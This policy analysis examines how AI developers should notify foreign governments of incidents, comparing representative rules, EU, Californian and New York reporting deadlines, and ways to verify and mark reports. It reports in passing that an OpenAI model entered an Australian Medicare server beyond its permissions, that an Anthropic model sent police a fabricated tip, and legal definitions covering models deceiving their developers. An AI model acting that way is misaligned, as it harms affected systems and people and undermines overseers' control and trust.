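South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to systems abroad if they affect users or markets in the country, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. A foreign AI business without an address there must appoint a domestic representative once it reaches a certain size. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists the thresholds, any one of which is enough:

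- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

A company may also need a representative if the Ministry of Science and ICT has fined it for ignoring a suspension or corrective order. The ministry set out these plans in September 2025, and The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that the duty would apply to both companies. A developer that opens its own office in Korea seems to be exempt. The ministry would then depend on that office, but OpenAI's Sydney office shows that having a local office does not determine who sends a warning.

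According to the legal publisher Chambers and Partners, the representative files the results of safety measures for models above a computing threshold, which Cooley gives as 10²⁶ floating-point operations in training. The representative also applies for official rulings on whether a system counts as "high-impact" and helps the company carry out safety measures for systems that do. These tasks are based on the ministry's paperwork, and none of them is to pass on a warning when something goes wrong.

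### Contact points in EU platform law

The Digital Services Act has separate requirements for contact points and legal representatives at online intermediaries, such as hosting services and platforms. Eduverse's *Due-diligence duties for all intermediaries and hosting services* reproduces the text. Article 11 requires every provider, wherever it is, to name a single point of contact that authorities can reach electronically, publish the contact details and list the languages it accepts. Article 13 requires a provider with no establishment in the Union to also appoint a legal representative and give the national regulator that person's name, postal address, email address and telephone number.

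Article 11 does not require anyone to answer quickly. Article 12, on contact points for users, requires that users be able to communicate "directly and rapidly" and not have to rely on automated tools alone. On the wording, users have a stronger claim to a prompt human reply than governments do, although Article 13 requires the legal representative to have enough resources for "timely" cooperation.

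The EU's rules on terrorist content come closest to requiring a duty officer. Hosting companies must remove such material within one hour of receiving an order, so their contact point has to work day and night, as Tech Against Terrorism's *Contact Point (TCO Regulation, 42 & Art. 15)* explains. The company may hire an outside firm to run it. The contact point's tasks are purely operational, and a separate legal representative handles legal matters. If an AI law gave developers several days to report an incident, they would have no reason to staff a contact point overnight.

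All these contacts exist mainly so that a government can reach a company. The Medicare warning had to go from the company to the government, and a representative in Canberra would not have told OpenAI's security team which Australian government office was staffed at the time.

### The named person in drug safety

The closest precedent for a post held by a named person comes from medicines. Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines, requires every company that holds a marketing authorisation to have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance permanently and continuously at its disposal. Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of drugs for side effects and other problems, including after approval. The qualified person must live and work in the EU, and the authorities receive their name and contact details. A company must show that it has someone in the post when it applies for the authorisation,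 so the contact is in place before the drug can be sold in the EU.

The qualified person is an individual who runs the company's safety monitoring, whereas an AI Act representative may be a firm that checks documents about someone else's work. EU guidance makes the qualified person the contact point for regulators 24 hours a day and expects the company to arrange cover for absences. The guidance also binds the regulators, since its part on quality systems, which the Romanian medicines agency ANM (2013) published, is addressed to national authorities and the European Medicines Agency as well as to companies. That part includes a section on preparing for public health emergencies.

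The post works partly because drug regulators have leverage that no AI regulator has. A drug company cannot get its authorisation without a qualified person, whereas in most countries an AI developer needs no government's permission to release a chatbot or test one internally. Inspectors also visit drug companies to check their monitoring systems, so they have a fair chance of finding out before an emergency that nobody answers the contact's telephone.

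Drug companies also receive reports of harm from doctors and patients, so the qualified person has a steady supply of information to act on. At an AI developer, most of the evidence is in the company's own logs, and the person who holds the post would need the authority to demand them from colleagues on another continent. The precedent is good evidence that a whole industry can fill such a post and keep it filled. It is weaker evidence that the person could act quickly enough, because a drug's side effects usually emerge over months, while a model can copy a database in minutes.

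### When the representative is only a letterbox

A company can satisfy most of these laws by paying a local firm to forward its mail. Data protection law shows how that happens. Taylor Wessing (2022) explains that under the GDPR, authorities can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to appoint a representative. They can sanction the representative only for breaching its own duties, not for the company's violations. A company therefore has a much stronger reason to appoint a representative than to choose a good one.

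In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €525,000 for Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses and telephone numbers and had no representative in the EU. That year the High Court in London, in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions*, threw out a claim against a representative over how the American company that had appointed it handled data. Few firms would take the job at an affordable price if courts could hold them liable for everything their clients did, but a representative with nothing at stake has little reason to press its client for answers.

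The Digital Services Act requires companies to give their legal representatives the "necessary powers and sufficient resources" to cooperate, and authorities can hold the representative itself liable if the company breaks the rules. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, wants the appointment on company letterhead, signed by a suitably authorised person, according to its *Designation of legal representatives*. The letter shows who appointed the representative, but not whether the representative could reach an engineer at the weekend.

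South Korea treats the representative's violations as the foreign company's own, so the company cannot blame the firm it hired. The penalty for appointing nobody is small, though. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about $20,000, which is 0.003% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the total revenue threshold. The ministry has also deferred fines for at least a year, so the first could not come before 2027. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association, criticizes the size thresholds as part of a law that spares companies any meaningful burden. That criticism matters less for standing contacts, because the thresholds still cover the largest developers, whose models are the most likely to cause a serious incident.

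No public study appears to measure how often representatives under any of these laws do more than forward mail. The evidence for the letterbox problem is mostly about incentives, but it is still persuasive because the laws punish leaving the post empty far more clearly than filling it with someone ineffective.

A letterbox representative gives an authority somewhere to send an order without having to serve papers in California, but would add little in an incident. Services Australia already had a way to reach OpenAI in September and was slow to use it, so a second address would hardly have helped. The greater danger is that a host government will treat the representative as its incident contact and never set up a real one. It is safer to keep the two posts separate, as the rules on terrorist content do, and to test the incident contact with an unannounced call at night a few times a year.

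### One front door or several

A government has to decide whether developers should report every kind of incident to one office or report each kind directly to the relevant specialist. The Medicare case concerned several specialists because it involved a security flaw, a possible offence and a model that had exceeded its limits.

A simple comparison helps. Let $h$ be the time a single office needs to pass a report to the right specialist. With several doors, let $p$ be the chance that the company picks the wrong one and $m$ the delay that follows. The single door is faster on average when

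$h < p \times m$

In Australia the news took about four days to get from the Australian Cyber Security Centre to the Prime Minister's office, which gives a rough value for $m$. If a single office hands reports on within an hour, it is the better choice as soon as companies would otherwise pick the wrong office more than about once in a hundred times. If it takes a day, they would have to pick wrongly more than once in four times. A single office is therefore a good idea only if its staff pass reports on at once.

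Even the AI Safety Institute had to wait those four days for the news, although many people would pick the Australian centre as the national contact for cyber incidents. The Straits Times reported that Albanese announced earlier in 2026 that Australia would set up an AI office to coordinate oversight and regulation. That office would make a natural contact for AI incidents, but only if it had staff at night and a list of people it must call.

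Specialist contact points have advantages that the formula leaves out. A CSIRT analyst can ask useful questions during the first call, while a general desk can only take notes. Companies may also withhold information if they expect a general desk to forward everything to the police.

EU platform law offers a compromise in which a member state may spread the work over several authorities but must choose one as Digital Services Coordinator, the single contact point for the Commission and for other countries' coordinators, according to the recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*. The specialists still deal with companies directly. In Slovenia, an authority that issues a decision to a platform sends a copy to the communications regulator, which forwards it to the coordinators in all the other member states, according to AKOS's *For government authorities*. Under a similar rule for AI incidents,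 a developer could call whichever specialist seemed right, and that office would have to copy the report to the coordinator within the hour. A wrong choice would then do little harm, because the coordinator would still see the report and could redirect it.

Tech Against Terrorism's *Why is it necessary to have a contact point or legal representative?* describes PERCI, a shared platform Europol built that helps deliver terrorist content removal orders to hosting companies across the EU. A similar system for AI incidents could let a developer reach all 27 governments through one channel, though someone in each government would still have to read the messages.

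### A small state without an AI safety institute

A small state cannot spare five or six people to wait for calls about AI, so it should use a desk that is already staffed at night. That could be the national CSIRT, the police operations room or the civil emergency centre. Many states already run round-the-clock focal points for health and cyber alerts. The officer on duty needs a single page listing who owns the affected system, who can switch it off and whom to wake in the government, but does not need to understand language models.

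Judging the developer's account of an incident is harder. A small state could ask a larger partner's AI safety institute to help, and agree with the developer in advance on what it may show the institute. Otherwise, the duty officer will have to ask the developer for permission to share its report during the incident.

Small states also have little power to make a developer appoint anyone. One of Korea's thresholds for requiring a representative is a million daily users, which is nearly half of Slovenia's population. A country of that size could copy Korea's revenue thresholds instead, but a developer might stay out of such a small market or ignore the rule. EU members avoid this problem by acting together, since one authorised representative under Article 54 serves the whole Union. Small neighbouring countries elsewhere could also ask for one representative and share a single government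 contact point.

A state acting alone can still write to each developer's security team, give its after-hours phone number, ask for theirs and place a test call. This requires no law, and developers have some reason to agree. OpenAI, for example, has promised immediate notification, which it can give only in countries where it has someone to call.

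## Which incidents are reported, and how fast

A duty officer needs to know which incidents to report and how soon, as well as whom to call. As of December 2026, the EU and California have the most detailed rules, and both sets are in force. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Australia has announced a reporting duty but not drafted it, and a British parliamentary committee has called for one.

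Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act, sets deadlines in days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it and Meta declined, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff from the evaluation group METR. Meta must still report serious incidents under Article 55, but it has no fixed number of days in which to do so.

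California's law, SB 53 (*Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act reached its final form in March 2026. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). IRMI, an insurance trade publisher, describes the reporting provisions in detail.

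| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Clock starts when | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| | Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same | Same |
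| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The company discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The company discovers the risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The company determines that one has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
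| | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The company discovers the risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| Australia (planned) | "Incidents", still without a definition | "Rapidly" | Undecided | Australian government |
| UK | No duty; a committee wants one | None | None | None |

The EU's Code gives companies twice as long to report a death as a network break-in. The drafters probably reasoned that it takes longer to establish that a model contributed to a death, and that a break-in is more urgent because the intruder may still be inside the network. The Code also lets companies miss its deadlines "in exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

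The fines in the United States are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### Harm or behaviour as the trigger

A short deadline does nothing if the event falls outside the definition, and California's definition is narrow. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

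- theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

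Only the deception category can apply before any harm occurs. The Medicare break-in hurt nobody, so SB 53 would have required a report only if the model had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

The same definition limits the 24-hour rule. A developer must disclose within a day if it discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must already meet that definition. If a company found its model inside a hospital's network before any patient was harmed, the 24-hour deadline would not apply on a literal reading, although a warning would do the most good at that point. California's officials might read the clause more broadly.

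New York uses the same term, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states define catastrophic risk identically. New York's law therefore probably doesn't cover many more incidents than California's, though it requires much faster reporting.

The EU's definition is broader but may not cover break-ins. The AI Act's list of serious incidents includes death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). It does not include cybersecurity breaches. The Code adds them with its five-day limit, but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority wherever the two conflict. A company whose model entered a server and harmed nobody could therefore argue that it had no serious incident to report. The AI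 Office would presumably disagree, and the company would have to weigh that dispute against the small effort of sending a report.

DLA Piper also points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which companies have criticised. For example, if a hospital loses its systems for two days and then restores them from backups, a lawyer could argue that the disruption was serious but not "irreversible", so the two-day limit would not apply.

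Australia seems likely to require reports based on a model's behaviour as well as the harm it causes. Its planned standards would require rapid notice of incidents such as "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions, according to an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. This requirement would have covered the Medicare case. But it would also produce more reports than regulators want, because models in training constantly depart from their developers' intentions, usually in trivial ways such as cheating on a coding exercise.

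Requiring reports only when a model acts on someone else's system without permission would remove most of that volume. Developers disclosed roughly fifteen such cases between July and October 2026, or about one a week, which one regulator could easily read. The true number is probably higher, since developers were still searching their old records.

None of these triggers would have produced a warning before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because nobody had died and no model had escaped control when OpenAI banned the shooter's account. The EU's ten-day limit for reporting deaths can apply when a model contributes indirectly, but only after someone has died. Warnings about dangerous users depend on a separate referral rule, like the one OpenAI has since revised, and a government that wants them has to ask for them in addition to incident reports.

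### Australia's planned duty and the British proposal

Australia's government announced its duty on 10 November 2026, together with the results of a review of the Medicare incident. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six obligations for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
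- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- adapt to new standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the proposed rules with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The government has not yet published a draft law, a start date, a definition of "incident" or a reporting deadline.

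The review made 18 recommendations, one of which was to consider mandatory reporting, with time limits, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by AI agents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the government accepted all 18 but has not released the full report, and that Albanese suggested national security was the reason.

Two of the other recommendations give a company's lawyers more reason to delay a first report. They call for the government to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules, and a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. The review also recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, but the ministers' announcement did not mention any.

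Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote to the Prime Minister on 12 October and then published a final report with 46 recommendations. These call for "clear incident reporting deadlines", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Without a deadline, a company required to report "rapidly" could still say, as OpenAI did in September, that it wanted to finish investigating first.

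Britain does not require AI developers to report incidents or near misses, one of ten weaknesses in the country's AI safeguards that the House of Commons business committee identified in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth*. According to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of parliament and a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. It also wants safeguards to apply during development, which would cover incidents like the Medicare one. The summary gives no reporting deadline.

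Prime Minister Andy Burnham told another parliamentary committee that developers should have to be transparent about risks and report incidents. He wants countries to agree on this and three other safeguards in a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Commons committee warned that ministers should not delay domestic protections while waiting for an international agreement.

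### When the clock starts

Each of these deadlines starts when the company learns something about the incident, not when the incident happens, so the weeks before OpenAI noticed the Medicare break-in would not have counted against it. A company that monitors its models badly can therefore report an incident long after it happens without missing a deadline.

The Code of Practice closes part of this gap. Companies that sign it must look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and must tell users and other firms how to report them. They must also keep records in advance, because the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident.

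Companies usually learn about an incident gradually, and the three laws treat the early stages differently. SB 53's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, a term the law does not define. The Code counts from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and its triggers include cases where the company suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". New York's 72 hours run from when the company determines that an incident has occurred or from when it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The sensible reading is that the earlier applies.

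New York's reasonable-belief test is the strongest wording because the company does not control whether it is met. Under US securities rules, by contrast, a public company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after it determines that the incident is material to investors, as the Singapore broadcaster CNA explained in September 2026. A company that has not yet decided whether an incident is material has no deadline. Under New York's wording, an investigator could later use the logs to judge what a reasonable person would have believed on a given day.

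If the company caused the damage itself, all three starting points should come early. Once OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare entry in August, the company would have struggled to argue that it had not "discovered" the break-in or become "aware" of it.

### Who hears about harm in a third country

SB 53 does not limit reportable incidents to California or the United States. If a frontier model escaped its developer's control and killed someone in Jakarta, the developer would have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, but that report would not by itself inform the Indonesian government.

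California law does not instruct officials to share incident reports with foreign governments. The relevant section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services send reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. A foreign government also cannot obtain the reports under California's public records law, because the section exempts the reports from it. From 2027 the Office must produce an annual summary using only anonymous and aggregated information, so a foreign ministry could at most learn that some kind of incident had occurred, without learning where.

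The 24-hour rule in California's law might extend to foreign authorities. It requires the company to report to "an authority", which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency "with jurisdiction" that is appropriate to the incident. If the people in danger are in Jakarta, the agency with jurisdiction is Indonesian. The rule adds "and as required by law", and a company could probably argue that calling the San Francisco police was enough. Still, this is the only provision in the law that could lead a company to contact a host government directly.

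New York's new office will have more freedom to share reports. It may send them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, taking into account the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate. That phrase seems broad enough to include a foreign government, but the office is not required to contact one.

The wording on deaths in the EU's Code likewise has no geographical limit, so a company that took it literally would report a death in Jakarta to the AI Office in Brussels. The Code does not cover what the AI Office should then tell Indonesia.

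Australia's planned duty would apply to companies that wish to operate in Australia, so a developer with no business there could be exempt even if its model broke into an Australian server. The drafters could avoid this by tying the duty to effects in the country, as South Korea's AI Basic Act does.

Chinese developers also report to their own authorities. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of AI companies describes Chinese rules that require providers to remove and report unlawful AI-generated content, but these rules don't cover break-ins. One of the companies, Z.ai, told the institute that it had a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, and a 24-hour communication protocol with contact points at government agencies. That is close to a standing contact, but Z.ai did not say whether any of the agencies were foreign. The institute found no published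 framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

The bills in the US Congress that would require incident reports had not passed by late November 2026, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. A host government that wants a warning therefore cannot rely on US federal law and needs its own rule or agreement.

### Singapore's request and OpenAI's reply

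On 13 October 2026, K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that he had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others, and that Singapore and many other countries wanted "full transparency immediately" when something went wrong. CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* quotes him as saying that governments need to know "in real time" exactly what has happened, as far as the companies themselves know.

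Shanmugam asked for whatever the company knew at the time, not a finished analysis. On the first day, that may be very little.

Chris Lehane responded for OpenAI two days later. The Straits Times reported that he promised to alert Singapore immediately once the company was "confident" of an incident, its usual condition, and said it was waiting to see whether Singapore would set "an actual timeline". Lehane supported binding rules and said that governments should choose their own deadlines within a common set of standards, since they differ on how much analysis they want first. He did not name any government that prefers to wait for deep analysis.

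A government could have good reasons to wait until the company has confirmed an incident. Each warning takes staff time to check, and a small agency may have nobody who can judge an incomplete account. Suppose that only one suspicion in ten is right and that the company takes six days to confirm one. Services Australia needed about a day to check OpenAI's claim once its staff had started. At that rate, a government that hears about every suspicion would spend about nine days checking false alarms to learn of one real incident six days sooner.

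Whether that is worth it depends on what the model is doing. If it may still be inside a hospital's network, a six-day head start is worth far more than nine days of an analyst's time. If it entered a statistics portal months ago and has since stopped, the head start matters less, though others may still be able to exploit the weakness it used.

OpenAI has some reason to insist on a filter. Lehane said that its review of old records covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI marking suspicious material for people to examine. Most of what such a system marks is probably harmless, and governments would learn to ignore a company that forwarded all of it. But a filter can work with a much lower bar than "confident". A person who has looked at the logs and thinks that a model has probably entered somebody else's system already knows enough to make a useful report.

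Lehane compared the norms he wanted with those for software vulnerabilities, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and waits for a repair before publishing. The comparison supports Singapore's side as much as OpenAI's, because the researcher delays telling the public, not the organisation that has to fix the flaw.

Singapore had still only made a request, and Shanmugam said that the companies had shown "an attitude of cooperation" and that talks were continuing. A week earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Australian parliament that they would welcome laws requiring them to report data breaches by their agents, and had acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify anyone.

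### Reporting in stages

Governments do not have to choose between an early report and a verified one if the company sends both. The EU already works this way for cybersecurity. Under Article 23 of the NIS2 directive, hospitals, power companies and other essential organisations report a significant incident to their national CSIRT or regulator in three steps:

1. An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, which flags whether it may be malicious or may affect other countries.
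2. A fuller notice within 72 hours, with a first assessment of severity and impact.
3. A final report within a month of the fuller notice, with the likely root cause.

The first step requires so little that an organisation can complete it while still investigating. The CSIRT should then reply within 24 hours where possible, and can offer help.

The Code of Practice also has stages, but its first report comes later and must contain more. That report has to cover seven points, including the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's recommendations to the authorities. A company may record that it does not yet know something. It then updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and sends a final report, with the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission's template apparently has no field for the stage of a report, and act legal's lawyers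 suggest adding one. This would help a duty officer, who has to treat a first suspicion and a settled finding differently.

California and New York require a developer to file one report and allow it to amend that report, so the developer does not have to share what it learns later.

For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the AI Act has separate deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days that do not apply yet. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that the first report may be incomplete, and that a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This notice gives the authorities a chance to ask for evidence before an engineer overwrites it.

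Staged reporting also makes mistakes easier to correct. If OpenAI had made its email to Services Australia the first of several messages and marked the question of stolen credentials as unresolved, the agency would have had a reason to replace its passwords and a date to expect news.

Fast reporting often requires the same few people to contain the incident and write about it. NIS2 keeps this burden small on the first day. For AI incidents, a standing contact could go further and accept the first warning by telephone, with four facts: which system the model may have entered, when, whether it may still be there, and how sure the company is. The two sides would also need an agreed way to withdraw a warning, so that the company sends a short message after a false alarm.

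### One incident under every rule

A hypothetical case shows how far apart the deadlines are. A Californian developer is testing an unreleased model that has internet access. On day 0, an engineer sees signs in the logs that the model has entered a foreign hospital's network and copied patient records. The company's investigators confirm this on day 6. The developer sells other models in the EU and has signed the Code.

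In the table, the first date assumes that the clock starts with the engineer's suspicion and the second that it starts with the confirmation.

| Rule | Nobody is hurt | A patient has died as a result |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Day 5 or day 11 | Day 5 or day 11 |
| California, SB 53 | No report | Day 15 or day 21 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Probably no report | Day 3 or day 9 |
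| OpenAI's promise to Singapore | Day 6 | Day 6 |
| Australia and the UK | No duty yet | No duty yet |

The EU dates are the same in both columns because the five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach expires before the ten-day limit for a death. If the intrusion had also seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital, the report would be due on day 2 or day 8. In California and New York, the developer would have to call an appropriate authority by day 1 or day 7 if the death made this a critical safety incident and other patients were still in danger.

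The EU reporting deadlines might not apply to models still in research. The Code's reporting commitment covers "the entire model lifecycle", including development, but a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could cite the Act's exclusion of such models.

Counting from day 6 instead of day 0 delays every legal deadline by six days, twice New York's 72-hour limit. Under New York's wording, the start date would depend on whether the log entries on day 0 were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. If an engineer wrote "the model appears to be in a hospital network" in a case file that day, the company would have difficulty justifying a count from day 6.

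Who is notified depends on the hospital's country. If the hospital is in Germany, the developer reports to the AI Office, and the hospital has its own duty to report under NIS2, which starts when it becomes aware of the incident. If the developer calls the hospital on day 0, the hospital would have to send the German authorities an early warning by day 1 and a fuller notice by day 3. If the developer calls on day 6, those deadlines would move to days 7 and 9. If it does not call, the hospital's duty does not start until its own staff notice something.

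If the hospital is in Singapore, a developer that follows OpenAI's practice would tell the Singapore government on day 6, while one that does what Shanmugam asked would tell it on day 0. In a country with neither a reporting rule nor its own incident contact, a developer could report a patient's death to authorities in Brussels and California but not to the government responsible for the hospital.

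## How a report is verified and kept confidential

When a developer warns a foreign government, the official who receives the message has to decide quickly whether it is genuine and who else may see it. The developer has to decide how much to put in writing.

### Checking the sender and the facts

OpenAI signed its warning to Services Australia "OpenAI Security Team", without a person's name (Landymore, *Here's the Email You Get When an OpenAI Model Hacks Your Organization*, 2026). A week later, *A fake ChatGPT billing email is after your OpenAI password* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a fraud in which an email with an invented bill for $23.80 led readers to a copy of OpenAI's login page. Staff who had seen that kind of email would have had good reason to distrust OpenAI's real warning.

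The simplest safeguard is a register, drawn up before launch, of the email accounts and telephone numbers each side will use. Mail systems can check automatically that a message came from the domain it names, which stops crude forgeries. However, they cannot detect an intruder who has taken over a real account, and a duty officer at 3am may miss a domain that is one letter off.

Exchanged keys give stronger proof of who sent a report. Each side creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and gives the other, the public key, to its counterpart. The sender signs the report with its private key, and the recipient's software uses the sender's public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The sender also encrypts the report with the recipient's public key, so that only the recipient's private key can open it. If a forger supplies the public key at the start, every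 later forgery will pass the signature check. To prevent this, the two contacts should compare the keys' fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the keys, in person or on a video call.

A call-back is still useful because a thief who breaks into the developer may steal its keys, and that break-in may be the incident being reported. The recipient has to hang up and dial the number on the register, because a caller can fake a number and software can imitate a voice.

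An AI developer's own model could also send a false message, just as one of Anthropic's sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. With email access, it could send a false incident report or a false all-clear from a genuine company account. Developers should keep the signing keys where no model can use them, and the call-back should reach a person on the register.

The company needs to verify the government's identity in the same way, because someone posing as an Australian official could ask for the logs, which may contain the exact steps for getting into an unrepaired server.

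A genuine sender can still be wrong about the facts, and the recipient can check them fastest if the message identifies something on the recipient's own machines. OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had created and read back a small test file on the server. With the name, location and creation time of such a file, an administrator could confirm the access in minutes, if nobody had deleted the file.

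### What the first message should contain

A first telephone call can be very short, but the written message that follows should let a stranger to the case start work. It needs:

- the contact's name and a reference number for the case;
- the affected system's address, and the times of the model's actions in Coordinated Universal Time, which avoids the confusion over dates that followed the Medicare break-in;
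- what the model did, in order, and what traces it left;
- what the company has not yet established, above all whether the model saw passwords or keys;
- what the company has done since, such as stopping the model, saving the logs and isolating any files the model took;
- whom else the company has told, when it plans to publish and when it will write again;
- a mark that tells the recipient how far the message may travel.

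OpenAI's email contained some of this, but OpenAI began by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability identified during our review" and only then disclosed that one of its models had used the weakness to read files. An agency will typically queue a reported vulnerability for repair, whereas a reported break-in should also prompt it to search for what the intruder took. OpenAI also gave an assurance about credentials that it later had to correct, when it would have been more useful to say that it had not finished checking.

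Kolt and colleagues suggest that an incident report describe the hazardous use but omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. This approach, which they call differential disclosure, can also limit which agencies within a government see details of a dangerous capability. A report of a break-in rarely needs to include users' names or conversations. A police referral, like the one OpenAI decided against in the Tumbler Ridge case, does need to include them, so it should go only to the police.

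### Marking a message for onward sharing

Cyber security teams already mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. The current version, from 2022, has four colours, one of which has a stricter variant.

| Mark | Who may see the message | Possible use in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | How to exploit a flaw that nobody has repaired |
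| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Log extracts that contain trade secrets |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know | The first written warning |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Signs that other security teams can look for |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public statement after the repair |

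A mark that is too strict can stop a warning from reaching anyone able to act. If OpenAI had marked its email RED, whoever opened it could not have forwarded it to the security staff without asking OpenAI first. AMBER would have let staff share it within Services Australia but not with the Prime Minister's office, which is neither part of that agency nor its client. A national CSIRT can pass an AMBER report to the bodies it protects, because they count as its clients.

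A standing agreement can list the government offices that count as one organisation when a report is shared. To share it with anyone else, the recipient has to ask the sender, much as the third-party rule in intelligence sharing requires the originator's consent. The company therefore needs someone who can give consent at night.

Caution is needed because each additional reader could leak the flaw. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that AI had cut the usual time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary of news reports. Services Australia needed more than 10 hours just to confirm the Medicare flaw.

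The protocol is a convention, and FIRST states that its marks do not override freedom of information laws. Ministers can also table such messages in parliament, as happened with the Medicare emails. A company's lawyers will therefore assume that journalists may quote any first message, whatever its colour marking.

### What the company and the government fear

Kolt and colleagues write that developers worry about losing trade secrets, damage to their reputation, legal liability and the risk that competitors will stay silent while they report. They add that a duty to disclose safety test results could lead some developers to test less rigorously. A company that expects a penalty for each discovery also has a reason to search fewer of its old logs. OpenAI found the Medicare entry through such a search.

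A company that hands over users' conversations may breach privacy law in one country while trying to help the police in another, and it may lose users who thought their chats were private.

The government's main fear is that the company will give a sanitised account, since the government usually cannot see the logs and depends on what the company chooses to include. Kolt and colleagues name misreporting, deliberate or accidental, as a threat to any reporting system, and suggest penalties for it and independent auditors to detect it. Punishing false reports is compatible with protecting companies from other penalties, since a company can avoid that punishment by being candid.

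Governments also fear learning of an announcement too late to prepare for it, as happened to Services Australia's staff in September. The two sides could agree to give each other, say, 48 hours' notice before publishing, except when people need an immediate warning. The government should not get a veto, because it may want to hide its own failures. OpenAI has offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments disclose such incidents, so this rule would be an easy test of that offer.

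### Australia's limited-use protection

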